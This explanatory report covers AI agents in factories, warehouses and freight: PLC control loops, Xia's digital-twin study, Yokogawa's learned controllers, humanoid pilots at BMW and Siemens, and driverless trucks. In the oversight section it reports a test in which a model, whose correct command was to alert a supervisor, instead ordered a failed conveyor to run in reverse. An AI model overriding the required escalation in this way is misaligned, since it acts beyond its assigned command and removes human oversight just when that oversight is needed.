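# AI agents in control of factories, supply chains and patient monitoring: what works now and what safe operation with little oversight requires

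## How an AI agent is connected to machines, sensors and patients

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through robots, machines or connected devices. Examples include a robot that picks parcels off a belt and software that reads a factory's temperature sensors and adjusts its furnaces. An agent is software that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most new agents use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, also use the term "agent" for software that combines other machine-learning techniques, if it makes decisions and starts actions on its own.

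An LLM produces text, which has to reach physical equipment before it can turn a motor or change a drug dose. Factories and hospitals already had most of this equipment. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), against three to five for office computing, so many agents will be connected to machines that were designed without them in mind. An Internet of Things (IoT) device is a sensor, instrument or machine that exchanges data over a network, often the internet, such as a refrigerated container that reports its own temperature.

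In most factories, a programmable logic controller (PLC) directly controls the machines. This industrial computer reads sensors and sends commands, in a fixed, fast cycle, to actuators, which are the moving parts such as motors, valves and switches. An operator gives the PLC a setpoint, the target value it must hold, and the PLC adjusts the actuators until the sensor reading matches. This is a closed loop, in which the measured result feeds back into the next command without a person's involvement. In an open loop, the equipment follows its settings whatever the result, and in manual mode people control everything.

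A bedside monitor measures heart rate or blood oxygen and sounds an alarm, and a nurse decides what to do. NIST describes industrial monitoring systems that also have no direct connection between sensor and actuator, and still counts them as operational technology (OT) with a human in the loop. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose itself, which changes the patient's glucose level and so the sensor's later readings. Software that can only read a monitor can mislead a nurse, and if it can also change a pump's settings, it takes over part of the nurse's job.

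### From a goal to a motor and back

Suppose a shift leader in a parcel depot types an instruction for an agent to clear the backlog at packing station 3 by six o'clock. The conveyor there runs at 0.3 metres per second, its PLC completes a cycle every 10 milliseconds, and the agent checks progress once a minute.

1. The agent receives the goal along with some context: the present speed, the number of crates waiting, and a list of the tools it may use.
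2. The LLM writes a plan, which is to raise the conveyor to 0.4 metres per second, wait, and count the crates again.
3. The agent issues a tool call, a line of structured text that names a function ("set speed"), a conveyor and a value. A conventional program reads the line and passes it on.
4. Supervisory software, the layer that also shows human operators the state of the plant, writes 0.4 into the PLC as the new setpoint.
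5. The PLC compares the measured speed with the setpoint and adjusts its signal to the motor drive.
6. The motor, which is the actuator, speeds up.
7. A sensor on the shaft measures the new speed and returns it to the PLC, which corrects again.
8. The supervisory software stores the readings. At its next check the agent receives them as text, with a fresh crate count, and the LLM either leaves the speed alone or makes another call.

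The PLC and the agent each run a closed loop, with the PLC's loop inside the agent's. The PLC's loop runs 6,000 times for each cycle of the agent's. Engineers have long nested loops this way, and NIST describes it as routine for one loop to supply the setpoint for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Using a language model to make the outer loop's decision is new.

The agent controls the motor only by changing a number, which the PLC follows precisely even if it is wrong. If the LLM had written 4 instead of 0.4, nothing in steps 5 to 7 would have corrected it unless an engineer had programmed a limit or fitted a separate safety function, such as a trip that cuts the power when the belt runs too fast.

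### The Purdue model

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort industrial systems into levels. Theodore Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed the model in the 1990s. Systems at the low levels interact directly with the physical process, and those at the high levels run the business. The table follows the numbering that CISA and ASD's ACSC use. Its time scales are typical and vary between plants.

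| Level | What sits there | Typical time scale | In the parcel depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Continuous, or milliseconds | Motor and shaft sensor |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Milliseconds to under a second | The conveyor's PLC |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one line or process | Under a second to minutes | The program that writes the setpoint |
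| 3 | Site-wide production management and data archives | Seconds to days | Work schedule for the shift |
| 4 | Business planning, orders and stock | Days to months | Customer orders |
| 5 | The wider company network | Days to months | Head office systems |

The numbering varies between sources. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a machine-communication industry body's summary of a closely related standard, puts the physical process itself at Level 0, sensors and actuators at Level 1, and PLCs at Level 2, and has no Level 5. A supplier who promises that its AI "stays above Level 1" may therefore mean that the AI never writes to a PLC, or only that it never bypasses one. It is safer to ask the supplier to name the equipment.

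The meaning of "real time" also changes with the level. According to the OPC Foundation, it means a few seconds after the event at Level 3, and daily or within a few hours of the end of a shift at Level 4. An LLM commonly needs seconds to answer, which is too slow for the PLC's job but fast enough for work at higher levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC place the typical LLM at Levels 4 and 5.

The levels also serve as a plan for dividing networks. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. An agent on the office network can write to a PLC only if someone has opened a path through those divisions. IoT devices fit this scheme less well, because a sensor that sends data straight to a cloud service skips most of the levels. For such systems NIST describes an alternative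 with three tiers (edge, platform and enterprise), in which the enterprise tier can send control commands through the platform tier to the devices.

### Xia's three-layer design

Xia's doctoral dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), sets out a general design for connecting agents to machines and tries it on a laboratory production line. The physical layer contains the machines, sensors and PLCs. The layer above it is a digital twin, a software counterpart that stays synchronised with the equipment. The agents run in a language model layer that interacts only with the twin.

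The twin describes the equipment and its current state, and it offers services, which are functions that other software can call. A program called the Data Observer uses fixed rules to turn raw signals into short written events. For example, when one bit in a controller flips, it records that a workpiece has reached a certain holder on conveyor C1. The events go into a log, and each agent receives the entries that concern its role. To act, an agent writes a command in a set format, and a second program, the Command Handler, matches it to a service and calls it. For larger tasks, a manager agent divides the user's request into skills of whole modules, such as transporting a part, and operator agents break each skill into single functions, such as running a motor.

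An agent in this design gets all its information about the production line as text from the digital twin, so the design depends on the twin being accurate, as Xia acknowledges. Describing a related experiment with a simulated mixing tank, Xia warns that missing or oversimplified state information can lead to adjustments that look plausible but are physically invalid.

The test results are encouraging but narrow. An early version, built on a 2022 OpenAI model, received 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of its plans ran without error and met the objective. Xia and colleagues tested a later version on 100 situations, each with a reference command. Without extra training, GPT-4o matched the reference in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. After training on examples of events and correct commands, it scored 100% on both routine cases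 and exceptions.

That last figure should be treated with caution. Xia notes that such training changes a model's behaviour on all inputs and is desirable only where the range of likely inputs is well known, which it tends not to be for exceptions. After the same training, a weaker model from Mistral improved on routine cases but fell from 19% to 9% on exceptions. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher without such training, but a single overall score would still hide this kind of gap between routine cases and exceptions.

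Xia's systems all ran in a laboratory, in simulation or on documents, and people remained involved to review and intervene. None of the agents was tested in a safety-critical setting without human review. The design mostly does not cover older plants whose parts lack modular digital descriptions. For simple, repetitive work, Xia recommends an ordinary PLC as more efficient and more reliable. Xia concludes that the agents are best understood as assistants, for use where people can supervise, review and override them.

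### Three things called autonomous

Part of the confusion lies in the word, which people apply to machinery of very different kinds.

Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, and it can run a bottling line through the night with nobody nearby. NIST says small PLC systems "primarily provide closed-loop control with minimal human involvement", so a supplier who advertises minimal human involvement may be describing something factories have had for decades. Xia calls a system that follows fixed rules an automaton and reserves "autonomous" for systems that reason about their objectives under partly unpredictable conditions.

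A learned controller for one task doesn't fit neatly into either of Xia's categories. It is a model trained on data or in simulation to, for example, hold a furnace at temperature with less gas or guide a gripper to a part. Nobody wrote out its rule, and it can fail on inputs unlike those in its training. But its inputs and outputs are fixed, so engineers can cap the output and test the controller across the range of conditions they expect.

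A general agent that plans takes a goal in ordinary language and composes a series of actions that nobody listed beforehand. With ten tools and five-step plans, there are 100,000 possible sequences, not counting the different values that can go into each call. This flexibility makes agents attractive where situations are too varied to write rules for, but it also means that testing the common cases covers little of what the agent could do.

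Evidence about one of these does not carry over to another. A PLC-controlled line may have run steadily for ten years, but that is almost no evidence about an agent that began sending it setpoints last month. Installations often contain all three. The depot might have a PLC on the belt, a learned vision model that counts crates and an agent that sets the speed, and a success rate for "the system" could describe any of them.

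### Three modes of oversight

The level of human oversight is a separate matter from the kind of machinery that is running. When every action needs approval, the agent proposes a command and waits for a person to accept it. This works for purchase orders, production schedules and many setpoints. It cannot work inside a PLC's cycle because, as NIST points out, people may be unable to meet the timing of fast processes. People therefore always approve actions at some level above the fastest control loop, and a claim that "a human approves every action" is incomplete unless the level is specified.

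Under supervision by exception, the agent acts on its own, and a person steps in when an alarm sounds or the agent asks for help. People still set the goals and can stop the system. This is what minimal oversight means in practice, and it works only if something notices the exception. In one of Xia's test cases, a conveyor had failed to move forward and the correct command was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ordered the conveyor to run in reverse, reasoning that this might clear a jam. A human evaluator gave that reasoning three points out of five for plausibility. If only the agent can call for a person, a mistake like this removes the supervision when it is needed, so something other than the agent must also be able to raise the alarm.

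With no supervision during operation, nobody watches the system or stands by to intervene. People may read the logs afterwards, but while the system runs, the only protection is what they built in beforehand. This category includes some systems that their owners would describe as supervised. For example, if the technician on call needs an hour to arrive and cannot intervene remotely, the system is effectively unsupervised for any fault that does its damage in ten minutes.

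One installation can use different modes for different commands. The depot's manager might let the agent vary the belt speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second, have it call for help outside that range, and require approval for every restart after a jam.

### Five questions for any claim of autonomous operation

Anyone who calls a system autonomous in a press release, sales presentation or internal proposal should be able to answer these questions. Vague answers are common, and they usually mean that the system is less autonomous than claimed.

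1. What does the AI decide? The answer should name the commands and the equipment that receives them. "It runs the line" could mean that an agent chooses setpoints, or that it writes a daily summary while PLCs do what they always did.
2. Who can veto it? A veto needs a person or a device that sees the command in time and has the means to block it. Someone who receives a report the next morning has no veto.
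3. How long has it run? Hours of real operation count here, along with the range of conditions they covered. Xia's 50 tasks and 100 test situations are test results, useful for judging a design, and nobody should read them as an operating record.
4. How often did people intervene? A system that ran for a month with three interventions is a different thing from one that ran for a month with three hundred, and both can truthfully claim a month of operation. The count should include quiet corrections, such as an operator who changes a setpoint back without logging it.
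5. What stops it when it is wrong? If the answer is that the agent checks its own work, then the error and the check can fail together. A better answer names something that works without the agent, and says what state it leaves the equipment in. Cutting the power is usually enough for a conveyor. It could kill a patient on a ventilator.

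## What AI already runs in factories

Survey figures suggest that physical AI is already common. In a survey of 3,235 business leaders by the consulting firm Deloitte (2026), 58% said their companies made at least limited use of it, and 80% expected to do so within two years. Manufacturing Dive (2026), a trade publication, cited the 58% figure alongside a prediction that the technology would go from niche to mainstream in 2026.

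The 58% covers much more than machinery that AI controls. Deloitte's definition of physical AI requires the AI to make decisions, but its survey question gave "robotics, automated machinery" as the examples, so a company with a twenty-year-old welding robot could truthfully have answered yes. Deloitte also counts smart monitoring and digital twins, which don't have to move anything.

Only 18% of respondents to Deloitte's survey reported moderate or greater use of physical AI. Deloitte describes them as 18% of the companies that use physical AI, but its regional figures (17% to 20% of organisations) suggest that it means 18% of the whole sample. If so, another 40% make limited use, which could be a single trial. DirectIndustry's *Physical AI Leaves the Lab* reports a similar gap in a Capgemini survey, in which 79% of organisations were engaging with physical AI and 27% were deploying or scaling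 it. None of these percentages shows how many systems act without a person's approval.

Individual deployments are more informative. Learned controllers already run parts of chemical plants. Robots with learned vision do narrow jobs in production, while humanoids are mostly still in pilots. Some agents that investigate faults are assistants in daily use, and others are designs that a vendor has only just released. Vendors sell programming assistants, but engineers still decide what goes into the controller. None of the deployments below gives a general planning agent standing authority over production equipment.

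### Learned controllers in chemical plants

The longest record comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber manufacturer, uses the column to separate butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid has to stay near a constant level or product quality suffers, and the company wants to heat it with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Weather changes keep disturbing this balance. The plant's distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that controls a whole plant as a PLC controls one machine, could not maintain it, and more advanced control software had also failed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

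Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed a reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Reinforcement learning software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at Nara, considers the design of the score the key to the method. For example, if the score rewarded saving steam but ignored the liquid level, the controller would ruin the butadiene while saving steam.

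The two companies introduced the controller in stages, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer case study:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the algorithm trained on it.
2. Plant staff helped to evaluate and refine the resulting controller. Operators typed the valve positions it proposed into the DCS themselves.
3. After safety checks, the controller moved the valves directly.

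The Yokkaichi controller chooses the valve positions itself, which is more direct control than the parcel depot's agent has over its conveyor. But it operates only two valves, for one task, so engineers can list in advance everything it can do.

The controller first ran for 35 days without a break in January and February 2022. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had run the column for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation throughout and a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. These are company figures, and the 40% refers only to the steam used to maintain the liquid level in this column. The later case study describes the controller as a routine part of operations. It keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff want to reach 2%.

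If something goes wrong, operators can switch the AI off and return to normal DCS control, and the plant has separate safety instrumentation. But operators seem to have been unsure about using this veto at first. According to the case study, several of them phoned a member of the production team during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say operators are now comfortable with it. Yokogawa has not published how often anyone took over, even though this system is well documented.

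It is also unclear which version of the controller produced the record. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The case study says a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. A retrained controller can behave differently from its predecessor, so anyone relying on a record like this needs to know how long each version ran.

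Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process. In October 2025 it announced that several learned controllers were operating the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a liquid called amine absorbs unwanted gases. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) gives the companies' initial results as 10–15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. The companies did not say how many interventions there were, and they were still working on a detailed evaluation.

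The rollout at Fadhili took three phases and began in a simulator. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the plant kept its interlocks, the automatic rules that block dangerous combinations of actions. Engineer Live also writes that the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training, though Yokogawa's definition includes this ability only "to a certain extent".

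The companies call these controllers "AI agents", but each was trained to control one process, so their results are not evidence that an LLM could run the same unit.

Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM control system that supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard. Sales began on 19 November 2026. More plants can now buy the method easily, but each will still need its own evidence, because a controller's record on a butadiene column doesn't show how it would perform on another plant's furnace. In the Emirates News Agency (WAM) report *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), Yokogawa executive Muhammad Nadeem said that demand for autonomous operation was strong but human expertise remained essential.

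### Robots and humanoids

Conventional industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need each part to be in the expected place. Robots with learned vision and movement can handle more variation. DirectIndustry lists quality inspection, machine loading, welding, packaging and pick-and-place among the uses that have moved beyond experiments. It reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn uses AI-powered robots for tasks such as inserting cables and tightening screws, with cycle times 20–30% better and error rates 25% lower. The error figure is hard to use without the original rate, because a 25% reduction could mean a drop from 4% to 3% or from 0.04% to 0.03%.

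At BMW, newly built cars drive themselves from the assembly line through testing to the finishing area, according to a Deloitte article on robotics. They follow a known route on company property, so their operating domain is much easier to define than it would be on public roads.

Humanoid robots have had the most publicity but have a much shorter record. The fullest account is *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, written by Figure, the robot's manufacturer. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for conventional six-axis robots to weld. They had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in about 2 seconds.

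Figure reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts during an 11-month deployment, working ten-hour weekday shifts. Its targets were a full cycle time of 84 seconds, correct loading of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human pauses or resets during a shift. Figure does not say whether the robots met any of these targets. It says it logged every intervention but has not published the count.

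At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over the published 1,250 hours, that averages roughly 150 seconds a cycle, well above the 84-second target. The robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so this does not prove that they missed the target. The 1,250 hours also equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, which is closer to six months of daily work than to 11.

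A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. A robot that just met the accuracy target, loading correctly in 99% of cycles, would still fail about four times a shift. If each failure needed a person, the robot would miss its target of zero interventions.

The forearm was the part that failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. Figure has retired the Figure 02 robots and taken them back from BMW. Figure calls the work a full deployment on an active assembly line, while Manufacturing Dive describes BMW as piloting humanoids. It is probably fairest to call it a finished pilot on an active line.

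Siemens tested a different robot, HMND 01 from the British company Humanoid, at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base. It picked up containers, carried them and set them down for human operators. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor by deploying humanoids* (2026) gives company figures of 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime, and a success rate above 90% for autonomous picking and placing. The companies say the robot met all its targets.

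If the success rate applies to each move, there were fewer than six failures an hour, because the rate was above 90%. The companies do not say what a failure involved or who dealt with it. A robot that misses its grip may lose only a few seconds trying again, but a person has to step in immediately if it drops a container in a walkway.

The table below extends the calculation to an eight-hour shift of 480 moves. It assumes that each move fails independently of the others, although real faults are often related.

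| Success rate per move | Expected failures in a shift | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | Practically zero |
| 99% | About 5 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | About 1 every two shifts | 62% |
| 99.99% | About 1 every 21 shifts | 95% |

Andy Lonsberry, who runs the welding-robot company Path Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that a demonstration that works 70% of the time is no use in manufacturing, and that factories need 99% or more. Werner Kraus of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, told DirectIndustry that going from 99% to 99.9% can take a disproportionate amount of engineering. By this standard, the published results of the Erlangen trial are far from what an unattended shift would need, though the trial was a respectable test of a new machine.

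Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Anders Billesø Beck of Universal Robots, which makes robotic arms, told DirectIndustry that wheels still work better than legs for most factory jobs, and that manufacturers can already buy mobile bases with arms. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the Erlangen robot, which has wheels, supports it. Hyundai has so far only announced plans to introduce its Atlas humanoid gradually over the coming years.

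### Agents that investigate faults

When a machine stops, much of the delay comes from finding out why. Records are in separate systems, and the person who knows the machine may be off shift. LLMs suit this work because it is mostly searching and summarising, and a wrong suggestion does no damage unless somebody acts on it.

Maintenance staff at BMW describe a fault to an AI assistant called "Factory Genius", which searches company data and user reports and suggests solutions within seconds. BMW Group's *How AI helps Maintain Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) compares the assistant to a search engine. It only makes suggestions, and a technician who disagrees can ignore them.

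In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026), the chip company, published a more ambitious design called the Factory Operations Blueprint. A "factory manager" agent uses an LLM to divide up a task and passes the parts to specialist agents. NVIDIA's example is a line that makes circuit boards:

1. An automatic camera inspection flags a possible defect on a board.
2. A visual inspection agent examines the board again.
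3. A fleet agent arranges for a robot to carry the board to a repair station.
4. Another agent looks for the cause in the machine data and writes a report with its evidence and a recommended fix.

The third step is a physical action, and the other three produce information. A factory that installed the whole sequence would therefore have a system that acts as well as advises, though the robot's task is modest. The blueprint leaves developers to define which decisions an operator must review, so who can veto an action will differ from one factory to the next. NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet agent with simulation software.

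The blueprint is a reference design in early access, so developers can apply to build with it, but it has no operating record. NVIDIA also describes agents at Siemens in Erlangen that simulate ways to fit a rush order into the production schedule. As a vendor, NVIDIA estimates that such a system can save 20% of costs at best.

Emerson, another supplier of industrial control systems, announced agents for its AspenTech software on 1 December 2026. The agents help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules and crude oil purchases. The user directs the tasks and acts on the results, according to the announcement, reprinted in Processing Magazine as *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026).

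Siemens's specialists expect agents to go further. Matthias Loskyll, who leads AI and robotics at Siemens Digital Industries, describes a group of agents in which one spots errors on a line, another finds the cause and a third adjusts the settings of an earlier process. In Siemens's *How Agentic AI Can Transform Industrial Operations*, he acknowledges that this gives up some control in a critical environment and asks how to design for it. At BMW, a wrong diagnosis wastes some of a technician's time. In Loskyll's example, the third agent would act on the wrong diagnosis and change the product before anyone had read the report.

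Companies may not be ready to supervise autonomous agents. Deloitte found that 23% use agentic AI at least moderately, so far mostly for software and office work, and only 21% report a mature model for governing such agents.

### Assistants for PLC programmers

Agents can also affect machinery through the programs they help to write. An engineer asks for a program, checks it and loads it into the PLC, which then runs it every few milliseconds with no AI involved. This is fixed automation, but it can still contain a mistake that an LLM made months earlier.

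Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R all sell programming assistants for their own controllers. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, point out that these products lack controlled evaluation data. The two researchers work at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA in Germany and have built an assistant of their own for Mitsubishi PLCs. It has four levels of access:

- At the advisory level, it only answers questions.
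- At the code level, it writes a program when the engineer asks for one.
- At the compilation level, the engineer starts a check that the program is valid, and the assistant receives any error messages.
- At the deployment level, the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The engineer starts every step that has a real effect, and so can veto it before the machine moves. Kersting and Benndorf tried the assistant on a demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant had the plant's list of signals and its existing programs, but the researchers also had to explain where the magazines were, which way the belt ran and in what order the pushers stood. An engineer who works at a plant every day knows such things without thinking about them, and so is likely to leave them out of a request.

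In the researchers' example, the programs compiled and the plant ran the new sequence. They have not yet measured how often the assistant is right. They also warn that compiling is a weak test, since a program can compile and still push the wrong disc off the belt.

Kersting and Benndorf collect published scores for other research systems. One method raised the success rate of generated programs from 47% to 72% on a manufacturing testbed. Another, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced programs that passed formal verification in 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones. These results are from 2024, and current models would probably do better. Spec2Control, a 2025 system for ABB controllers, made 98.6% of the connections between control functions correctly across 65 test cases, and its developers report that it cut engineering effort by 94–96%.

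Saving programming effort makes review more important and harder. If an assistant cuts a week's programming to a few hours, the engineer who approves the program has spent much less time thinking about the process than one who wrote every line. A program can fail in ways that a quick reading misses, as a later section explains.

### Why lights-out factories rarely need agents

A lights-out factory, also called a dark factory, runs with nobody on the production floor, so it can operate in the dark. The term often applies to just one line or one night shift, and people arrive in the morning to load materials, clear faults and do maintenance. A lights-out factory does not necessarily use AI.

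Most lights-out production runs on fixed automation. Engineers choose a stable product, make every part arrive in the same position and write a rule for each fault they expect, usually to stop the machine. Xia concluded that an ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC) suits simple, repetitive work better than an LLM, so an LLM would add little to such a line.

Agents and learned robots are most useful where products and conditions vary, but those are also the hardest places to run without staff. At a 99% success rate per move, fewer than one shift in a hundred would pass without a failure (see the table of success rates), and on an unattended line a single failure can stop production until morning. A factory could let an agent handle the failures, but the general models in Xia's tests were weakest at handling exceptions. An agent that clears jams at night is a promising idea, but it has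 no track record until someone measures newer models on a real line.

AI may well eventually extend unattended production to more kinds of work. Loskyll expects robots with learned behaviour to handle textiles, cables and irregular parts, which programmed robots handle poorly. Manufacturers have often had to redesign a workplace around the limits of their machines, and more adaptable machines would reduce that cost.

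Deloitte expects factories to use more AI and people to keep working in them. In its robotics article, it predicts that AI-enabled robots will move from niche to mainstream use, but that mass adoption of humanoids is several years away. ProcessOnline's *Physical AI set to transform industrial operations* quotes Chris Lewin, Deloitte's AI lead for Asia Pacific, on "transforming factories into learning systems that sense, decide and improve continuously". In its survey report, Deloitte expects staff to concentrate on judgement, exceptions and oversight.

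Siemens's specialists reject the idea of fully autonomous plants more plainly. Loskyll is "deeply convinced" that both engineering and daily operation will need people, and neither he nor his colleague Samir Desai expects dark factories. Jan Van Den Bossche of Rockwell Automation, a competitor, also told DirectIndustry that he does not expect "human-free factories". Their caution is more credible because both companies sell automation and would profit from a rush towards unattended plants. It also fits the deployments so far, where people remain responsible for whatever the AI cannot handle.

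### The deployments compared

The operating figures in this table come from the companies involved. The Fraunhofer demonstration is the researchers' own account.

| Deployment | Status | What the AI decides | Who can veto it | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller at ENEOS Materials | Production | Positions of two valves | Operators, who can return to normal control | 35 days, then almost a year by March 2023; in routine use since |
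| Learned controllers at Fadhili | Operating, under evaluation in October 2025 | Control actions in the acid gas removal unit | No person named; existing safety functions still apply | No hours published |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Finished pilot on a live line | Movements to load sheet metal | People, who can pause or reset the robot | More than 1,250 hours over 11 months |
| HMND 01 at Siemens | Pilot | Movements to pick, carry and place containers | No person named | More than eight hours of uptime |
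| Factory Genius at BMW | Production, advice only | Which repairs to suggest | Maintenance staff, who can ignore the advice | Announced July 2025; no hours published |
| NVIDIA's factory blueprint | Reference design in early access | How to investigate a defect, when to send a robot, which fix to recommend | Operators, for the decisions that developers select | None |
| Fraunhofer's PLC assistant | Laboratory demonstration | The text of a control program | The engineer, before the program reaches the PLC | One demonstration plant |

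## What AI already runs in warehouses and supply chains

Supply chains use AI to move goods, with warehouse robots and driverless trucks, and to decide how many to order, where to keep them and which way to send them. A robot failure usually happens within seconds and somebody nearby can see it, but a bad order is only a number in a database until the pallets arrive, perhaps three weeks later.

The evidence is much better for AI that moves goods than for AI that orders them. Robots and trucks running specialised software already do commercial work within narrow limits. For language-model agents that place orders, the most detailed evidence comes from simulations and a small office shop.

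### Amazon's robots

In 2025 Amazon put its one millionth robot to work, in a network of more than 300 facilities. Many of its robots are drive units, wheeled machines that carry goods across the warehouse floor. Amazon has to coordinate thousands of them, and traffic jams are a problem.

Amazon manages the traffic of its warehouse robots with DeepFleet, a foundation model (a large model that learns from broad data and can serve several purposes). AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says DeepFleet cuts the robots' travel time by 10%. The effect on a whole warehouse is probably smaller. If a robot spends half its working time travelling, for example, the cut would save 5% of its working time.

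*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), the paper behind the model, compares how well four designs predict what a fleet will do. All four were trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots. One design uses the neighbourhood of a single robot, for example, and another treats the whole fleet as an image. A good prediction can help a planner avoid a jam, but the comparison did not measure live traffic, so it does not confirm the company's 10% figure.

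DeepFleet operates in known buildings where one company owns all the robots. Many people still work in those buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon just deployed its one millionth robot in its warehouses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of Amazon's 1.56 million employees are warehouse staff, and that the robots will soon outnumber them. Neither number shows how many people supervise the robots or how often they step in.

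### Driverless freight trucks

Aurora had ten driverless freight routes across the southern United States in July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Its trucks drive the long highway stretches. One customer, Value Truck, plans to use them between Dallas and Laredo and between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Aurora says this will free Value Truck's drivers for local freight.

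Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told investors in the summer that 25 trucks were operating, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. The company aims to have 30,000 in 2030.

Some trucks described as "driverless" have carried a human observer. When Aurora began driverless runs in 2025, the observer sat in the back seat. Weeks later, the truck maker PACCAR asked for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the truck still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora launched trucks built to run without an observer in July 2026. Its fleet had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, so almost all of those miles had a person on board. The record is also short, since four or five long-haul trucks would cover that distance in a year at 100,000 miles each.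 PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved runs without an observer when the new trucks started work.

Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. By late October it had built just over 20 new ones and planned to be building 20 a week in early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Four weeks at that rate would add only 80, so the target depends on how many trucks its factory partner built in November. Late parts and quality checks had already slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). Land Line also reports that the haulier Charger Logistics has agreed to own and operate 500 of the trucks, but *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investors' article, describes the agreement as a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500.

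When a truck stops on the shoulder of a US highway, the driver must set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Federal regulators have granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning lights on the cab instead. Aurora says its lights are likely to be at least as safe as triangles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and the Truck Safety Coalition opposed the exemption, and the coalition complained of a "scarcity of information". Anyone who removes a person from a vehicle or machine should first list everything that person did, including tasks that arose only when something broke.

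Other companies are at a similar stage. Kodiak AI had ten driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions in late 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and expected to begin long-haul driverless runs in the second half of 2026.

### What an ordering agent does

Suppose the parcel depot uses 200 cardboard boxes a day, and a delivery takes five days. An agent that orders boxes would work roughly like this, with all the numbers here as assumptions:

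1. It forecasts use during the wait for a delivery: 5 × 200 = 1,000 boxes.
2. It adds a safety stock of 300, which makes a target of 1,300.
3. It subtracts the 600 boxes on the shelf and the 400 already on order.
4. It orders the remaining 300.

If the agent fails to count the 400 boxes already on order, a mistake people also make, it orders 700, and the depot soon has more boxes than its shelves can hold.

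Allocating stock means dividing a limited amount between places. If the supplier can send only 900 boxes to three depots, the agent has to decide which depot gets less than it needs. Rerouting means changing a journey under way, for example by sending a late truck to a nearer depot. All of these decisions are sent as commands to business software at Level 4 of the Purdue model, where a person usually has time to check them. But a retailer with thousands of products has too many orders for a person to think about each one.

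Ordinary software has long placed routine orders without approval, using rules like the one above. Language models are much newer to this work. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* that most applications so far use one model for one narrow task, such as forecasting demand. Emerson's refinery-planning agents leave crude oil purchases to the user, and the agent in the best-known shop trial had no way to make payments.

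### The office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces an excerpt from its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

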